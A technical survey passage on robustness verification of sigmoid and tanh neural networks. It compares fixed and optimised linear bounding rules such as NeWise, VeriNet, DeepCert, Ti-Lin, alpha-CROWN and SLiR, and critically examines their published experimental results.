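1. If the chord on the overestimated interval is a valid upper line, use it.
2. Otherwise, take the tangent at the right end of the underestimated interval, provided that it is valid on the whole overestimated interval.
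3. If it is not, take the line through the left end of the curve that touches it on the concave side.

The rule for lower lines is the mirror image. (The paper's formula for the third step uses the left end of the underestimated interval, but that line would cut below the curve further left. The mirrored formula for lower lines correctly uses the overestimated interval.) A poor guess of the range can loosen the bounds but cannot make them unsound. If the two intervals coincide, the rule gives the end-exact lines of NeWise.

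DualApp estimates the range in one of two ways. The first runs randomly chosen inputs from the box through the network and records the smallest and largest value each neuron receives. The second computes the gradient of each neuron's weighted sum at the original input and takes one step up and one step down. The paper is inconsistent about which estimate is more precise, but in its comparison on 16 sigmoid networks, the gradient version always certified larger radii and took longer.

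Wu and colleagues attribute this advantage to more accurate ranges, but their tuning results suggest that DualApp may owe some of its success to being a compromise between the two older rules. They tried step lengths from 0.05ε to ε, where ε is the size of the box, and the certified radius was largest at about 0.45ε. In the first hidden layer, where weighted sums are linear in the input, a step of ε finds the exact range, while a step of 0.45ε covers only 45 percent of the distance from the middle of the interval to its end. On an interval where the sigmoid is concave, the shorter step therefore puts the tangent point a little under halfway between the minimal-area choice and the end-exact one. If only accuracy mattered, the full step should have worked best, at least in that layer. In later layers a long step can overshoot, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

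Random sampling moves the tangent point even less. For a first-layer neuron with 784 incoming weights of equal size, 1,000 uniformly random inputs reach only about 7 percent of the way from the middle of the interval to its ends, because the random changes mostly cancel. For a 3×3 filter with nine equal weights, they reach about 60 percent. The sampling version should therefore choose nearly the same lines as VeriNet in the first layer of a fully connected network. The extremes of a random sample also grow very slowly with its size, which would explain why adding samples beyond about 1,000 hardly increased the certified radius.

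The main results are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues ran the sampling version with 1,000 samples on 17 sigmoid networks and averaged the certified radii over 100 images for each network. It gained 0.5 to 5 percent over VeriNet on the six fully connected networks and 2.5 to 29 percent on the 11 convolutional ones. The median gain over NeWise across all 17 was about 3.5 percent. On the 16 tanh and arctan networks in the main text, DualApp gained up to 42.75 percent over NeWise but never more than 3.3 percent over VeriNet.

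DualApp's headline gain of 71.22 percent is over RobustVerifier, on an eight-layer convolutional network trained on Fashion MNIST, where it raised the average radius from 0.08246 to 0.14119. NeWise reached 0.14551 on that network, the only one of the 17 on which any competitor beat DualApp. Wu and colleagues attribute this exception to NeWise's optimality for monotone networks, in which all neurons rise or fall together with each input. They note that a network with mixed weights may happen to be monotone, but they don't report checking whether this one is.

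They also describe the extra running time as small. In their table, DualApp took about 3 to 42 times as long per network as the other tools did on average, and the largest ratio was on a network of only 60 neurons. DualApp took 44 seconds on the slowest sigmoid network.

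## How the per-neuron criteria compare on trained networks

Several verifiers from 2020 to 2022 chose each neuron's lines by a fixed rule, because finding the best lines for a deep network takes so much computation. No theorem ranks these rules on mixed-weight networks, so they have to be compared experimentally. The results below are from 2022, and verifiers that optimise their lines have since become standard.

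### Three rules on twenty sigmoid networks

Zhang and colleagues collected 20 pre-trained sigmoid networks with mixed weights, 11 convolutional and 9 fully connected. For each network, they averaged the certified radii from the DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier rules over 100 random images.

VeriNet's minimal-area rule had the larger average on 13 networks and DeepCert's on 7. On 14 of the 20 networks, the averages differ by 0.0001, the smallest difference the table can show. A typical case is a small MNIST network, where the averages are 0.0077 and 0.0076. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, about forty times that difference.

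The score of 13 to 7 is not stable either. A later table in the paper gives percentage differences for the same networks to two decimals, and by that measure VeriNet is ahead on 10 networks and DeepCert on 8, with 2 ties. All four networks whose result changed had a gap of 0.0001 in the first table, so rounding probably explains the discrepancy.

VeriNet's and DeepCert's rules often pick nearly the same lines, so the small gaps between them are unsurprising. On [−2, 2] the rules agree exactly, and on [−1, 5] the areas under their upper lines differ by less than two percent. RobustVerifier, which builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint, came last on all 20 networks, by as much as 22 percent. The experiment therefore supports avoiding RobustVerifier's rule but gives hardly any reason to prefer VeriNet's to DeepCert's.

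A small difference in the average could come from large gains on some images that mostly cancel large losses on others, or from a tiny gain on every image. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small average difference reflects a big difference on individual images, but the paper doesn't report how often each rule wins image by image.

### Narrower intervals and larger radii

To find out why the winner varies, Zhang and colleagues ran the interval tracking that inspired their end-exact lines. For each neuron in the two networks, they plotted the relative differences between the two verifiers' intervals in width, lower end and upper end. VeriNet had won on one of these networks and DeepCert on the other.

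On the network where VeriNet did better, most of its intervals were narrower than DeepCert's from the second layer to the output, except in the sixth layer. On the other network, VeriNet's intervals grew wider than DeepCert's from layer to layer.

The widths are better evidence than the ends. The paper takes a positive (l − l′)/l′ to mean that VeriNet's lower end l is higher than DeepCert's lower end l′, which is right only if l′ is positive. If l = −1 and l′ = −2, for example, VeriNet's lower end is tighter, but the ratio is −0.5.

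The pattern fits the idea that good early lines narrow the later intervals, which then allow better lines. It can't show how much of the larger radius comes from this, because the two verifiers also use different lines in the final pass. One could test this by computing the intervals with VeriNet's rule and running the final pass on them with DeepCert's lines, then doing the reverse. If the narrower intervals explain the larger radius, it should appear with those intervals whichever rule the final pass uses.

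The pattern also doesn't single out any rule. The plots cover only VeriNet and DeepCert, so they don't show whether end-exact lines produce narrower intervals.

### End-exact lines on mixed weights

The same paper then reports results for NeWise's end-exact rule on the 20 networks, where Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. The end-exact lines gave a larger average radius than DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier on all 11 convolutional networks. On all 9 fully connected networks, their average radius was about 5 to 12 percent smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet, though it was still larger than RobustVerifier's on 7 of the 9.

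| Network | End-exact | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 × 50 | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.0065 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 500 | 0.0685 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 0.0570 | 0.0539 | 0.0543 | 0.0522 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.1191 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.0314 | 0.0312 | 0.0312 | 0.0311 |

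The gains over DeepCert and VeriNet on convolutional networks ranged from 0.6 percent to about 36 percent, with a median near 5 percent. The 36 percent gain, on the eight-layer MNIST network in the table, is an outlier, since the next largest was 6.4 percent. The "up to 122.22%" in the paper's introduction is again a ratio of standard deviations, this time in a comparison with RobustVerifier.

That outlier may be an error. A later paper by Wu and colleagues, which shares several authors with the NeWise paper, reports radii for 12 of the same networks. On 11 of them, NeWise's averages match the earlier ones up to rounding. On the eight-layer network, the three rivals' averages also match, but NeWise's is 0.0956 instead of 0.1191. With the later number, its gain over DeepCert falls from 36 percent to about 9 percent. Neither paper comments on the change. The end-exact lines do best on this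 network with either number, but the largest gain in the experiment is doubtful.

### Do shared weights make a network monotone?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that weight sharing may explain the split. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so its neurons share their weights. This may make the network more likely to be monotone, and end-exact lines are provably best for score ranges in monotone networks.

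Weight sharing alone can make neighbouring neurons respond in opposite directions to the same input. If a one-dimensional filter has weights 1 and −1, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and its neighbour computes x₂ − x₃, so raising x₂ lowers the first and raises the second. Any filter with both positive and negative weights creates such conflicts because neighbouring neurons reuse it. If signs were random, only one 3×3 filter in 256 would have nine weights of the same sign.

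Weight sharing leaves fewer weights whose signs have to agree, and training doesn't choose signs at random, so the suggestion could still be right. But each neuron in a convolutional layer also has only a few inputs, unlike in a fully connected layer. This leaves fewer paths between an input and a later neuron, so there are fewer chances for their signs to disagree. Testing a layer with the same local connections but separate weights at each position would distinguish the two explanations. If end-exact lines still did better there, sharing would not be the cause.

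One could also measure how close each network is to monotone, possibly with the ratio of exact to interval-arithmetic width that Mao and colleagues use. The number of negative weights would not work as a measure, because the sign reversals described earlier change it without changing the function. If monotonicity is the reason, networks with a higher ratio should show larger gains from end-exact lines, including among networks of the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues report no such measurement.

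### Other activations and other regions

Later results show that convolution is at most part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues tested ten convolutional networks with tanh and arctan activations, and the end-exact lines did worse than VeriNet's on all of them, by 17 to 20 percent. On six fully connected tanh and arctan networks, they did worse by 25 to 29 percent. On a fully connected sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, however, they beat VeriNet by 3 percent and DeepCert by 16 percent. Convolution seems to help the end-exact lines with every activation, but the choice of activation matters at least as much.

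Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), working outside the group, reported consistent results in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, the first version of the Ti-Lin paper. They tested 35 convolutional networks with S-shaped activations. Under box perturbations, NeWise beat both VeriNet and DeepCert on six of the nine sigmoid networks but lost to both on all 26 tanh and arctan networks.

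Sigmoid outputs are never negative, unlike those of tanh and arctan, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this makes the trained weights "prone to be non-negative". The output range can't affect the verifier directly. Since σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), any sigmoid network can be rewritten as a tanh network with rescaled weights and adjusted biases that computes the same function. Each rule then picks the correspondingly rescaled lines, and the certified radius stays the same. Any effect of the output range must therefore come through the weights that training finds, as Xiao and colleagues propose, but they report no statistics on those weights.

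Their data contain a more telling comparison, which the paper doesn't discuss. Besides boxes, they certified each network on ℓ₂ balls, which limit the straight-line distance from the original image, and ℓ₁ balls, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. In a box, each pixel has its own limit, so neurons that depend on different parts of the image can reach the ends of their intervals at the same time. In an ℓ₁ ball, all pixels share one limit, so pushing one neuron to the end of its interval leaves no room to change the pixels that affect a neuron in a different part of the image. The ℓ₂ ball is between these two cases.

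If end-exact lines win because neurons reach their ends together, they should do worse in the ℓ₂ ball than in the box, and worse still in the ℓ₁ ball. The four-layer MNIST networks show this pattern:

| Activation | Region | End-exact (NeWise) | Minimal area (VeriNet) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Box | 0.0372 | 0.0359 | +3% |
| Sigmoid | ℓ₂ ball | 0.2165 | 0.2409 | −10% |
| Sigmoid | ℓ₁ ball | 0.4843 | 0.5601 | −14% |
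| Tanh | Box | 0.0090 | 0.0101 | −11% |
| Tanh | ℓ₂ ball | 0.0594 | 0.0824 | −28% |
| Tanh | ℓ₁ ball | 0.1417 | 0.2097 | −32% |

All nine sigmoid networks follow the same order, and the end-exact lines don't beat VeriNet's on any of them in either ball. Each comparison uses the same network and weights, so neither the architecture nor the training can explain the change. This is the best evidence in these papers that end-exact lines depend on neurons reaching their extremes together. It also means the argument for non-negative networks doesn't carry over to ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ balls, where neurons can reach their minima at different inputs even if every weight is positive.

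### Ti-Lin's claim

The abstract of Xiao and colleagues claims linear constraints for S-shaped functions that are better than those of both neuron-wise and network-wise tightest tools, meaning VeriNet and NeWise. Ti-Lin's rule uses a number that the other rules ignore, the value m that a neuron's weighted sum takes on the original, unperturbed image:

1. If m ≥ 0, the upper line is the tangent at m, provided that it is valid. Otherwise it is the chord or, if the chord isn't valid, the line through the left end that touches the curve on the concave side.
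2. The lower line is then the chord if valid, and otherwise the line through the right end that touches the curve on the convex side.
3. If m < 0, the two sides swap roles.

In the first hidden layer, this rule is the same as VeriNet's, because the weighted sum is linear in the input and m is exactly the midpoint of the interval. The rules can differ only in later layers, where approximation errors and the curvature of the activations can move m away from the midpoint.

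As expected, the differences in the tables are mostly small. Under box perturbations, Ti-Lin's average radius was within 2 percent of VeriNet's on 32 of the 35 networks. The three exceptions are the six-layer MNIST networks, one per activation function, where Ti-Lin's radius was 10 to 21 percent larger. On those three, Ti-Lin gained only about 1 percent or less over DeepCert, while VeriNet fell 8 to 16 percent below DeepCert. VeriNet and DeepCert were within 2 percent of each other on the other 32 networks. A fault in the VeriNet runs for the six-layer architecture would explain these results.

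The paper's summary percentages overstate Ti-Lin's advantage. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin outperforms both VeriNet and DeepCert in 93.33 percent of cases (42 of 45), but in 27 of those 42 it only ties with the better of the two to the last printed digit. Against NeWise, they report wins in 94.29 percent of cases (99 of 105). All six losses are among the nine sigmoid networks under box perturbations, so NeWise won two-thirds of the cases in that setting. The abstract's claim therefore holds for tanh and arctan and for the two balls, but not for sigmoid networks under box perturbations.

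Xiao and colleagues prove that Ti-Lin's lines are valid but do not prove that they are the tightest for a whole network. The later version of the paper, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, presents Ti-Lin as a verifier for networks with MaxPool layers, which output the largest of several inputs.

### Weaknesses the experiments share

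The names in these tables refer only to the tools' rules for choosing lines. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented all the competing methods in Python, and Xiao and colleagues built all of theirs on the CNN-Cert framework. This makes the comparison of lines fair, since everything else stays the same. But the released version of VeriNet propagates bounds differently and splits hard problems into cases, so its users would get a different radius from the one listed here for its rule.

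The ranking may also depend on the final check. Ti-Lin's algorithm, as printed, compares the certified lower bound on the correct class's score with the certified upper bound on each rival's score, instead of bounding the margin directly. This choice matters in the two-neuron network from earlier, where the minimal-area lines gave the better bound on each score but the end-exact lines gave the better bound on the margin.

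The samples are small. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 images per network, and Xiao and colleagues used 10. On the small MNIST network where VeriNet led by 0.0001, the standard deviation of its radii across images was 0.0028. The difference may still be meaningful because both rules ran on the same images, but without the spread of the paired differences, one can't tell whether another hundred images would reverse the order. Xiao and colleagues found very small p-values on MNIST, but their significance tests pool results from the same networks under three kinds of region. These results are not independent, and a consistent advantage of a fraction of a percent would also be statistically significant.

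Most of the evidence comes from researchers comparing their own tools with others. DeepCert, NeWise and DualApp share authors, and each did better than its competitors in the paper that introduced it, at least on the networks it was meant for. Wu and Zhang reported improvements of up to 286.28 percent for DeepCert in 2021, and a year later DeepCert was one of the baselines for NeWise and Ti-Lin. Results are more convincing when they go against the researchers' own tool, as with NeWise's losses on fully connected networks, which its developers published.

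The most serious omission from these experiments is a baseline that optimises its lines by gradient steps. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues included Fastened CROWN, which had existed since 2019. Zhang and colleagues did run a gradient search on networks with one hidden layer, and it certified radii 15 to 71 percent larger than DeepCert's. On the 20 deeper networks, DeepCert's and VeriNet's rules never differed by more than about 3 percent. The one-hidden-layer results don't establish how much a gradient search would gain on deep networks, but they suggest that the fixed rules may differ far less from each other than from the best available lines.

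*A Tale of Two Approximations* (2023) continued the work on fixed rules and, like DualApp, uses underestimates to guide the choice of lines. Leading verifiers moved away from fixed rules. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, adjusts its lines by gradient steps, and a fixed rule now mostly supplies the starting point.

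## Choosing tangent points by optimisation

A verifier can choose the lines by optimising the certified output bound, rather than by a fixed rule that uses only l and u. Each line gets a parameter, such as its tangent point. The verifier computes the gradient of the bound with respect to all the parameters, moves them in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Algorithm 1 of the NeWise paper does this for one hidden layer. Current verifiers do it for deep networks, but optimising the lines jointly is hard there, and the verifiers are not guaranteed to find the best ones.

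These methods don't need that guarantee, because every permitted parameter value gives a valid line. A search that stops early or in the wrong place returns a weaker bound, but still a valid one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore classifies both α-CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, and plain CROWN as incomplete but sound.

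### α-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed α-CROWN for ReLU networks. CROWN sets the slope α of a ReLU's lower line αz to 0 or 1 by comparing areas. α-CROWN starts from a quick rule like this and then adjusts α by gradient steps. If a step takes α outside [0, 1], the verifier moves it back to the nearest limit (projection).

With fixed pre-activation intervals, the best values of α give the same bound as a linear programming solver. α-CROWN can do better because it recomputes the intervals from the current lines at every step, so the gradient also reflects how a line in an early layer narrows the intervals of later layers. A linear programming solver can't optimise the intervals too, since the problem stops being linear once they are variables. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the gradient search soon overtakes the solver's bound. Running the solver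 again with the improved intervals gives only a slightly better bound than the search found.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this method, also won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as Kern and colleagues note. Its developers' description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) shows how much they valued good intervals. The 2021 version used an exact solver to find the tightest possible intervals for as many neurons as time allowed, and α-CROWN for the rest.

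### What a gradient step does to a tangent point

For sigmoid-like functions, the effect of a gradient step has a simple form. Suppose an activation enters the bound with coefficient a, and its line has slope m and touches the curve at d. The height of the line at z is σ(d) + m(z − d). When m changes slightly, d moves too, but the two terms that contain d' s movement cancel because m = σ′(d). The height therefore changes at the rate z − d. The verifier evaluates the bound at the worst input, so

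change in the bound per unit of slope = a(z̄ − d),

where z̄ is the value that the neuron receives at that input. (In later layers, z̄ is the value that the earlier lines give for the neuron's weighted sum.) A small step uphill always moves the tangent point towards z̄. This agrees with the minimax rule for one hidden layer.

The toy network from the first section has the margin 3σ(z₁) − 2σ(z₂) + 1. With minimal-area lines, the worst input is (−1, −1), where z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The lower line for the first neuron touches the curve at −0.917, so the rate is 3(−2 + 0.917) = −3.25 and its slope should fall. For the second neuron's upper line the rate is −2(0 − 0.917) = 1.83, but its slope is already at the largest useful value, 0.204, so projection keeps it there. Steps of 0.01 times the rate give:

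| Steps taken | Slope of the lower line | Its tangent point | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | −0.917 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.172 | −1.266 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.150 | −1.496 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.134 | −1.658 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.184 | −1.134 | 0.152 |

The best possible bound is 0.286, with the tangent point at −1.64. The first three steps achieve most of that gain, but the third overshoots slightly. The worst input then jumps to (1, −1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, and the fourth step moves both lines towards those values. Every row is a valid proof, so the verifier can keep the best one. Smaller steps near the end would get closer to 0.286.

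### Ranges for sigmoid and tanh

The useful range of a sigmoid's tangent point depends on the interval, which changes during the search, whereas α in a ReLU network always lies between 0 and 1. For an upper line, the tangent point's range is 0.917 to 2 on [−2, 2], but about 0.71 to 1.5 on [−1.5, 1.5]. A tangent at 0.8 is valid on the narrower interval but cuts below the curve at the left end of the wider one. If a step widens an interval, the verifier must therefore recompute the range and project the tangent point onto it again before using the bound.

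Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended the adjustable lines in α,β-CROWN to more functions. Their system, GenBaB, also splits hard problems into cases. For the sine function, they first check whether the chord is a valid bound on either side. If it is, they use it without optimising it. Otherwise, they use a tangent and optimise its tangent point. Where the sine is S-shaped, they follow the treatment of sigmoid-like functions in *Fastened CROWN*.

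For products of two variables, Shi and colleagues instead blend two valid bounds that both minimise the enclosed volume, using an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. Any blend of valid bounds is valid, so this would be safe for a sigmoid too, but the bounds would be looser than necessary. On [−2, 2], the upper bound halfway between the steep line and the endpoint tangent has slope 0.155 and intercept 0.599. The tangent with the same slope has an intercept of 0.586, so it is lower everywhere.

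The designer of a verifier also has to decide whether all bounds share one set of parameters. The formulas of Xu and colleagues have a single α for each ReLU neuron whose interval contains 0. Using separate lines for every target neuron, as in *Fastened CROWN*, avoids conflicts between targets, but the number of parameters grows quickly. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, one shared pair of lines per neuron requires at most 6,000 slopes, while separate lines for both ends of every hidden interval after the first layer require 7.5 million.

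Shi and colleagues report how many of 100 MNIST images their tool certifies with CROWN's fixed lines and with optimised lines, before any splitting into cases. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can certify more than that.

| Network | Fixed lines | Optimised lines | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
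| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 63 | 81 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 49 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | 84 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 18 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 24 | 72 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 44 | 58 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 55 | 69 | 98 |

Optimisation increases the number of certified images on every network, adding a total of 59 for sigmoid and 123 for tanh, out of 400 each. These gains are much larger than the differences between VeriNet's and DeepCert's rules in the previous section, although those experiments measured radii and used other networks.

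Some of the gain from optimisation on the tanh networks arises because CROWN's starting rule is poor. DeepPoly's fixed lines certify 38 and 39 images on the first two tanh networks, compared with 18 and 24 for CROWN's. The optimised lines still beat DeepPoly's on all eight networks.

A second experiment used only CIFAR-10 images that CROWN's fixed lines had failed to certify and for which an attack had found no counterexample. Optimised lines certified 16 to 43 of 100 such images on four sigmoid networks, and 25 and 6 on two tanh networks.

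### Two numbers for a whole network

König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, search a far smaller space. They describe every tangent point in the network with two shared numbers, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For an upper line, the verifier first tries the tangent at s. If that line is invalid, it tries sψ, then sψ², and so on until it finds a valid one. With s = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5 on [−2, 2], it rejects 0.5 and 0.75 and accepts 1.125. Lower lines work the same way on the negative side. (The printed range for ψ is negative there, which would flip the tangent point's sign at each step, so a positive multiplier is presumably meant.)

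SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program, chooses s between 0.01 and 2 and ψ between 1.01 and 3. It fits a statistical model to the bounds computed so far, then tries the pair of values that looks most promising. This needs no gradients. König and colleagues allow 150 trials for each image, and each trial computes the bound for the whole network.

They report that the average certified bound improves by a mean of 25 percent across 16 settings, each with 100 images. One setting accounts for much of this, and the median improvement is 12 percent. In that setting, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with the largest perturbation, the average bound rises from −15.611 to −5.506, which they list as a 184 percent improvement. They also calculate the percentages by dividing the change by the new bound instead of the old one. Dividing by the old bound gives 65 percent for that setting and about 15 percent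 on average across all 16.

Improving a bound certifies another image only if the bound crosses zero. Across all 16 settings, the number of certified images rises from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. Of the eight additional images, one comes from the setting with the 184 percent improvement and three come from a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with the smallest perturbation.

The result is still interesting because the baseline for the 12 sigmoid settings already used lines optimised with α-CROWN. The four tanh settings used fixed lines, so their baseline is weaker. König and colleagues write that α-optimisation was not implemented for tanh, although Shi and colleagues reported tanh results with optimised lines in the same year.

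A converged gradient search with a free parameter for each line should rarely give worse bounds than two numbers shared by the whole network, but using the shared numbers improved the average bound in most of the sigmoid settings. The gradient search had therefore stopped short of the best lines. It may have needed more or smaller steps, or it may have reached a local optimum, which is possible when intervals change during the search and several bounds share the same lines. The paper doesn't make clear whether gradient steps also followed SMAC's choice. If they did, the gain would come from a better starting point. Running the gradient search from several starting points, with the same computing time as SMAC, would help to separate these explanations.

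The MNIST results contain another sign that the searches had not converged. When the perturbation shrinks from 0.3 to 0.12, the baseline's average bound falls from −5.153 to −9.484, and the number of images it certifies falls from three to zero. SMAC's average bound also falls, from −4.175 to −8.563. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so any lines valid for the larger box are also valid for the smaller one and give a bound at least as good. Either the table contains an error or both searches were far from the best lines at 0.12.

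König and colleagues also find that SMAC's tangent points cluster around a particular value, and suggest that there may be an optimal region for them. The method itself would produce such a cluster. If an interval lies entirely on the concave side, the tangent at any positive point is a valid upper line, so the printed algorithm immediately accepts s for every such neuron, even when s is outside the neuron's interval and the line is therefore dominated.

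### SLiR: choose the slope, then shift the line

SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, optimises slopes instead of tangent points. Its upper line of slope m has the intercept described in the first section,

b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of [σ(z) − mz],

and its lower line uses the minimum instead. Every slope gives a valid line, so the program doesn't have to work out whether it needs a chord or a tangent.

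The maximum can occur only at l, at u, or at a point inside the interval where σ′(z) = m. For the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Writing s for σ(z), we get s(1 − s) = m, so

s = ½ ± √(¼ − m) and z = ln(s/(1 − s)).

Take m = 0.15 on [−2, 2]. The two solutions are s = 0.816 and s = 0.184, which give z = 1.491 and z = −1.491. The values of σ(z) − 0.15z at the four candidate points are:

| z | −2 | −1.491 | 1.491 | 2 |
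|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(z) − 0.15z | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.593 | 0.581 |

The largest value gives the upper line 0.15z + 0.593, which touches the curve at 1.491. The smallest gives the lower line 0.15z + 0.407.

For tanh, the derivative is 1 − tanh²(z), so the candidates are z = artanh(±√(1 − m)). The paper's main text misprints artanh as arctan, but its appendix has the correct formula. With m = 0.5 on [−2, 2], the correct formula gives a tangent point of 0.881 and an intercept of 0.266. The misprinted formula gives 0.615 and 0.240, and the resulting line is unsound because it cuts below the curve.

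As described earlier, Kern and colleagues restrict the slope to the range [a_min, a_max] of the envelope's own slopes. They then write it as

m = a_min + (a_max − a_min)σ(θ)

and optimise θ, which can be any real number. The sigmoid here has nothing to do with the network's activation function. It keeps the slope inside its range without projection, and it makes a step in θ comparable for neurons with wide and narrow ranges.

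They tested this on six MNIST networks with different activation functions. One of these functions, LogLog (1 − exp(−eᶻ)), is sigmoid-like. On the LogLog network, SLiR certified 23 images before optimisation and 32 after. Direct optimisation of the slope raised the number only to 24.

The transformation may have a drawback when a slope starts at the end of its range. To find the starting θ, one inverts the formula:

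θ = ln((m − a_min)/(a_max − m)).

The paper prints a_max − a_min in the denominator, which does not give the inverse. On [−2, 2], the minimal-area upper line has slope a_max, which would make θ infinite. Kern and colleagues avoid this by keeping the slope at least one millionth of the range away from either end, which should limit θ to about 13.8. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so their 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 would barely move the line. In the toy network, both lines would start at the end of their ranges, and the bound would stay near 0.139. But SLiR finds its starting slopes numerically, so they may be far enough from the end to avoid the problem.

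### Checking the result at four points

SLiR's four candidate points are the same as those in Zhong and colleagues' validity check. Their privacy-preserving system searches for good lines outside the cryptographic proof, which only has to show that the final lines are valid and that the bounds follow from them.

The exact condition requires knowing which of the two points with slope m lie inside the interval. Revealing this would leak information about l and u, and therefore about the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues replace it with a test that needs no such case distinction. Let z₁ ≤ 0 ≤ z₂ be the two points where the curve has the slope of an upper line h. The line is valid if

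- h is on or above the curve at l, u and z₁, and
- (u − z₂)(h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

The product allows the line to be below the curve at z₂ if z₂ is beyond the interval. On [−4, 0.5], for example, the sigmoid's chord is a valid upper line with slope 0.134, and z₂ is 1.66. At z₂, the extended chord is 0.062 below the curve, but both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the condition holds.

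This test is sufficient but not necessary. Zhong and colleagues prove that CROWN's lines pass it. Optimised tangents also pass it. If an upper line is tangent to the curve at z₂, the product is zero, and the line is above the curve at z₁ because the curve is steeper than the line everywhere between the two points. The system could therefore accept optimised lines for sigmoid-like functions, although the paper mentions α-CROWN support only for ReLU.

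A longer search for tangent points would not make each line harder to check. For a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, producing a proof takes about 327 seconds with sigmoid activations and 226 with ReLU, while CROWN itself takes about half a second. Using a separate set of lines for every target neuron would require more checks, since each set would need its own.

### What optimisation costs, and why area still matters

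Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. They ran both methods on four processor cores, trying to certify the same 100 images against a perturbation of 8/255. Both methods used 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones.

| Network and method | Certified at the start | Certified after optimisation | Time for the start | Total time |
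|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, α-CROWN | 27 | 33 | 16.3 s | 3,185 s |
| Sigmoid, exact SLiR | 29 | 33 | 205 s | 4,966 s |
| Tanh, α-CROWN | 10 | 20 | 18.5 s | 3,579 s |
| Tanh, exact SLiR | 16 | 21 | 201 s | 4,953 s |

("Exact" means that SLiR used the formulas above. A version that approximates the curve with short straight pieces took longer and certified two fewer sigmoid images.)

Optimisation multiplies α-CROWN's running time by almost 200. Each additional certified image takes about 530 seconds on the sigmoid network and 360 on the tanh network. These times were measured on CPUs, whereas α-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so they are a better guide to relative than to absolute running time.

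The verifier can save time by trying fixed lines first and optimising only if they fail. Of the 33 sigmoid images that α-CROWN certifies, 27 need no optimisation. Xu and colleagues also stop searching on a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive or no longer improves. They allow 100 steps for the initial problem but only 10 for each subproblem after splitting.

Optimising the lines can even save time overall when a verifier splits problems into cases, because tighter bounds mean fewer cases. On ReLU problems of medium difficulty, Xu and colleagues report that an older verifier based on linear programming took 1,335 seconds on average. Handling many cases in parallel with unoptimised lines took 1,470 seconds. With optimised lines, verification took 362 seconds without parallel cases and 42 seconds with them.

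Minimal area remains useful for choosing the lines from which a gradient search starts. The verifier needs these lines before the first step to compute the intervals and a bound to differentiate, when the worst-case input is still unknown.

The tanh results show how much the starting lines matter. In an example from Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN's initial pair of lines encloses an area of 7.48, while SLiR's encloses 4.54. Before optimisation, SLiR certifies 16 tanh images and α-CROWN only 10. After optimisation the counts are 21 and 20, so in this experiment the gradient steps mostly made up for the worse start. König and colleagues' results suggest that the start can matter more when the perturbation is large.

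SLiR starts slowly because it minimises area with 100 gradient steps, a method that works for almost any activation function. Sigmoid-like functions don't need these steps, because the midpoint rule finds the line of minimal area almost immediately. Using that rule would probably remove most of the 200 seconds without changing the search that follows.

Shi and colleagues also use area to decide where to split a neuron's interval, which has to be settled before the search. They precompute good splitting points and store them in a table, which takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network. The table has to work for every image, so it can't depend on the bound for any particular one.

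## What no choice of single lines can recover

In the two-neuron network of Zhang and colleagues, the best lines certify a margin of at least 0.307, but the true minimum margin is 0.334. The difference comes from the neuron x₃ = σ(x₁ + x₂). At the worst input, x₁ + x₂ is 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.500 but its upper envelope on [−2, 2] equals 0.527.

No valid upper line on that interval passes below the envelope, so neither a different line nor additional lines would give a tighter bound.

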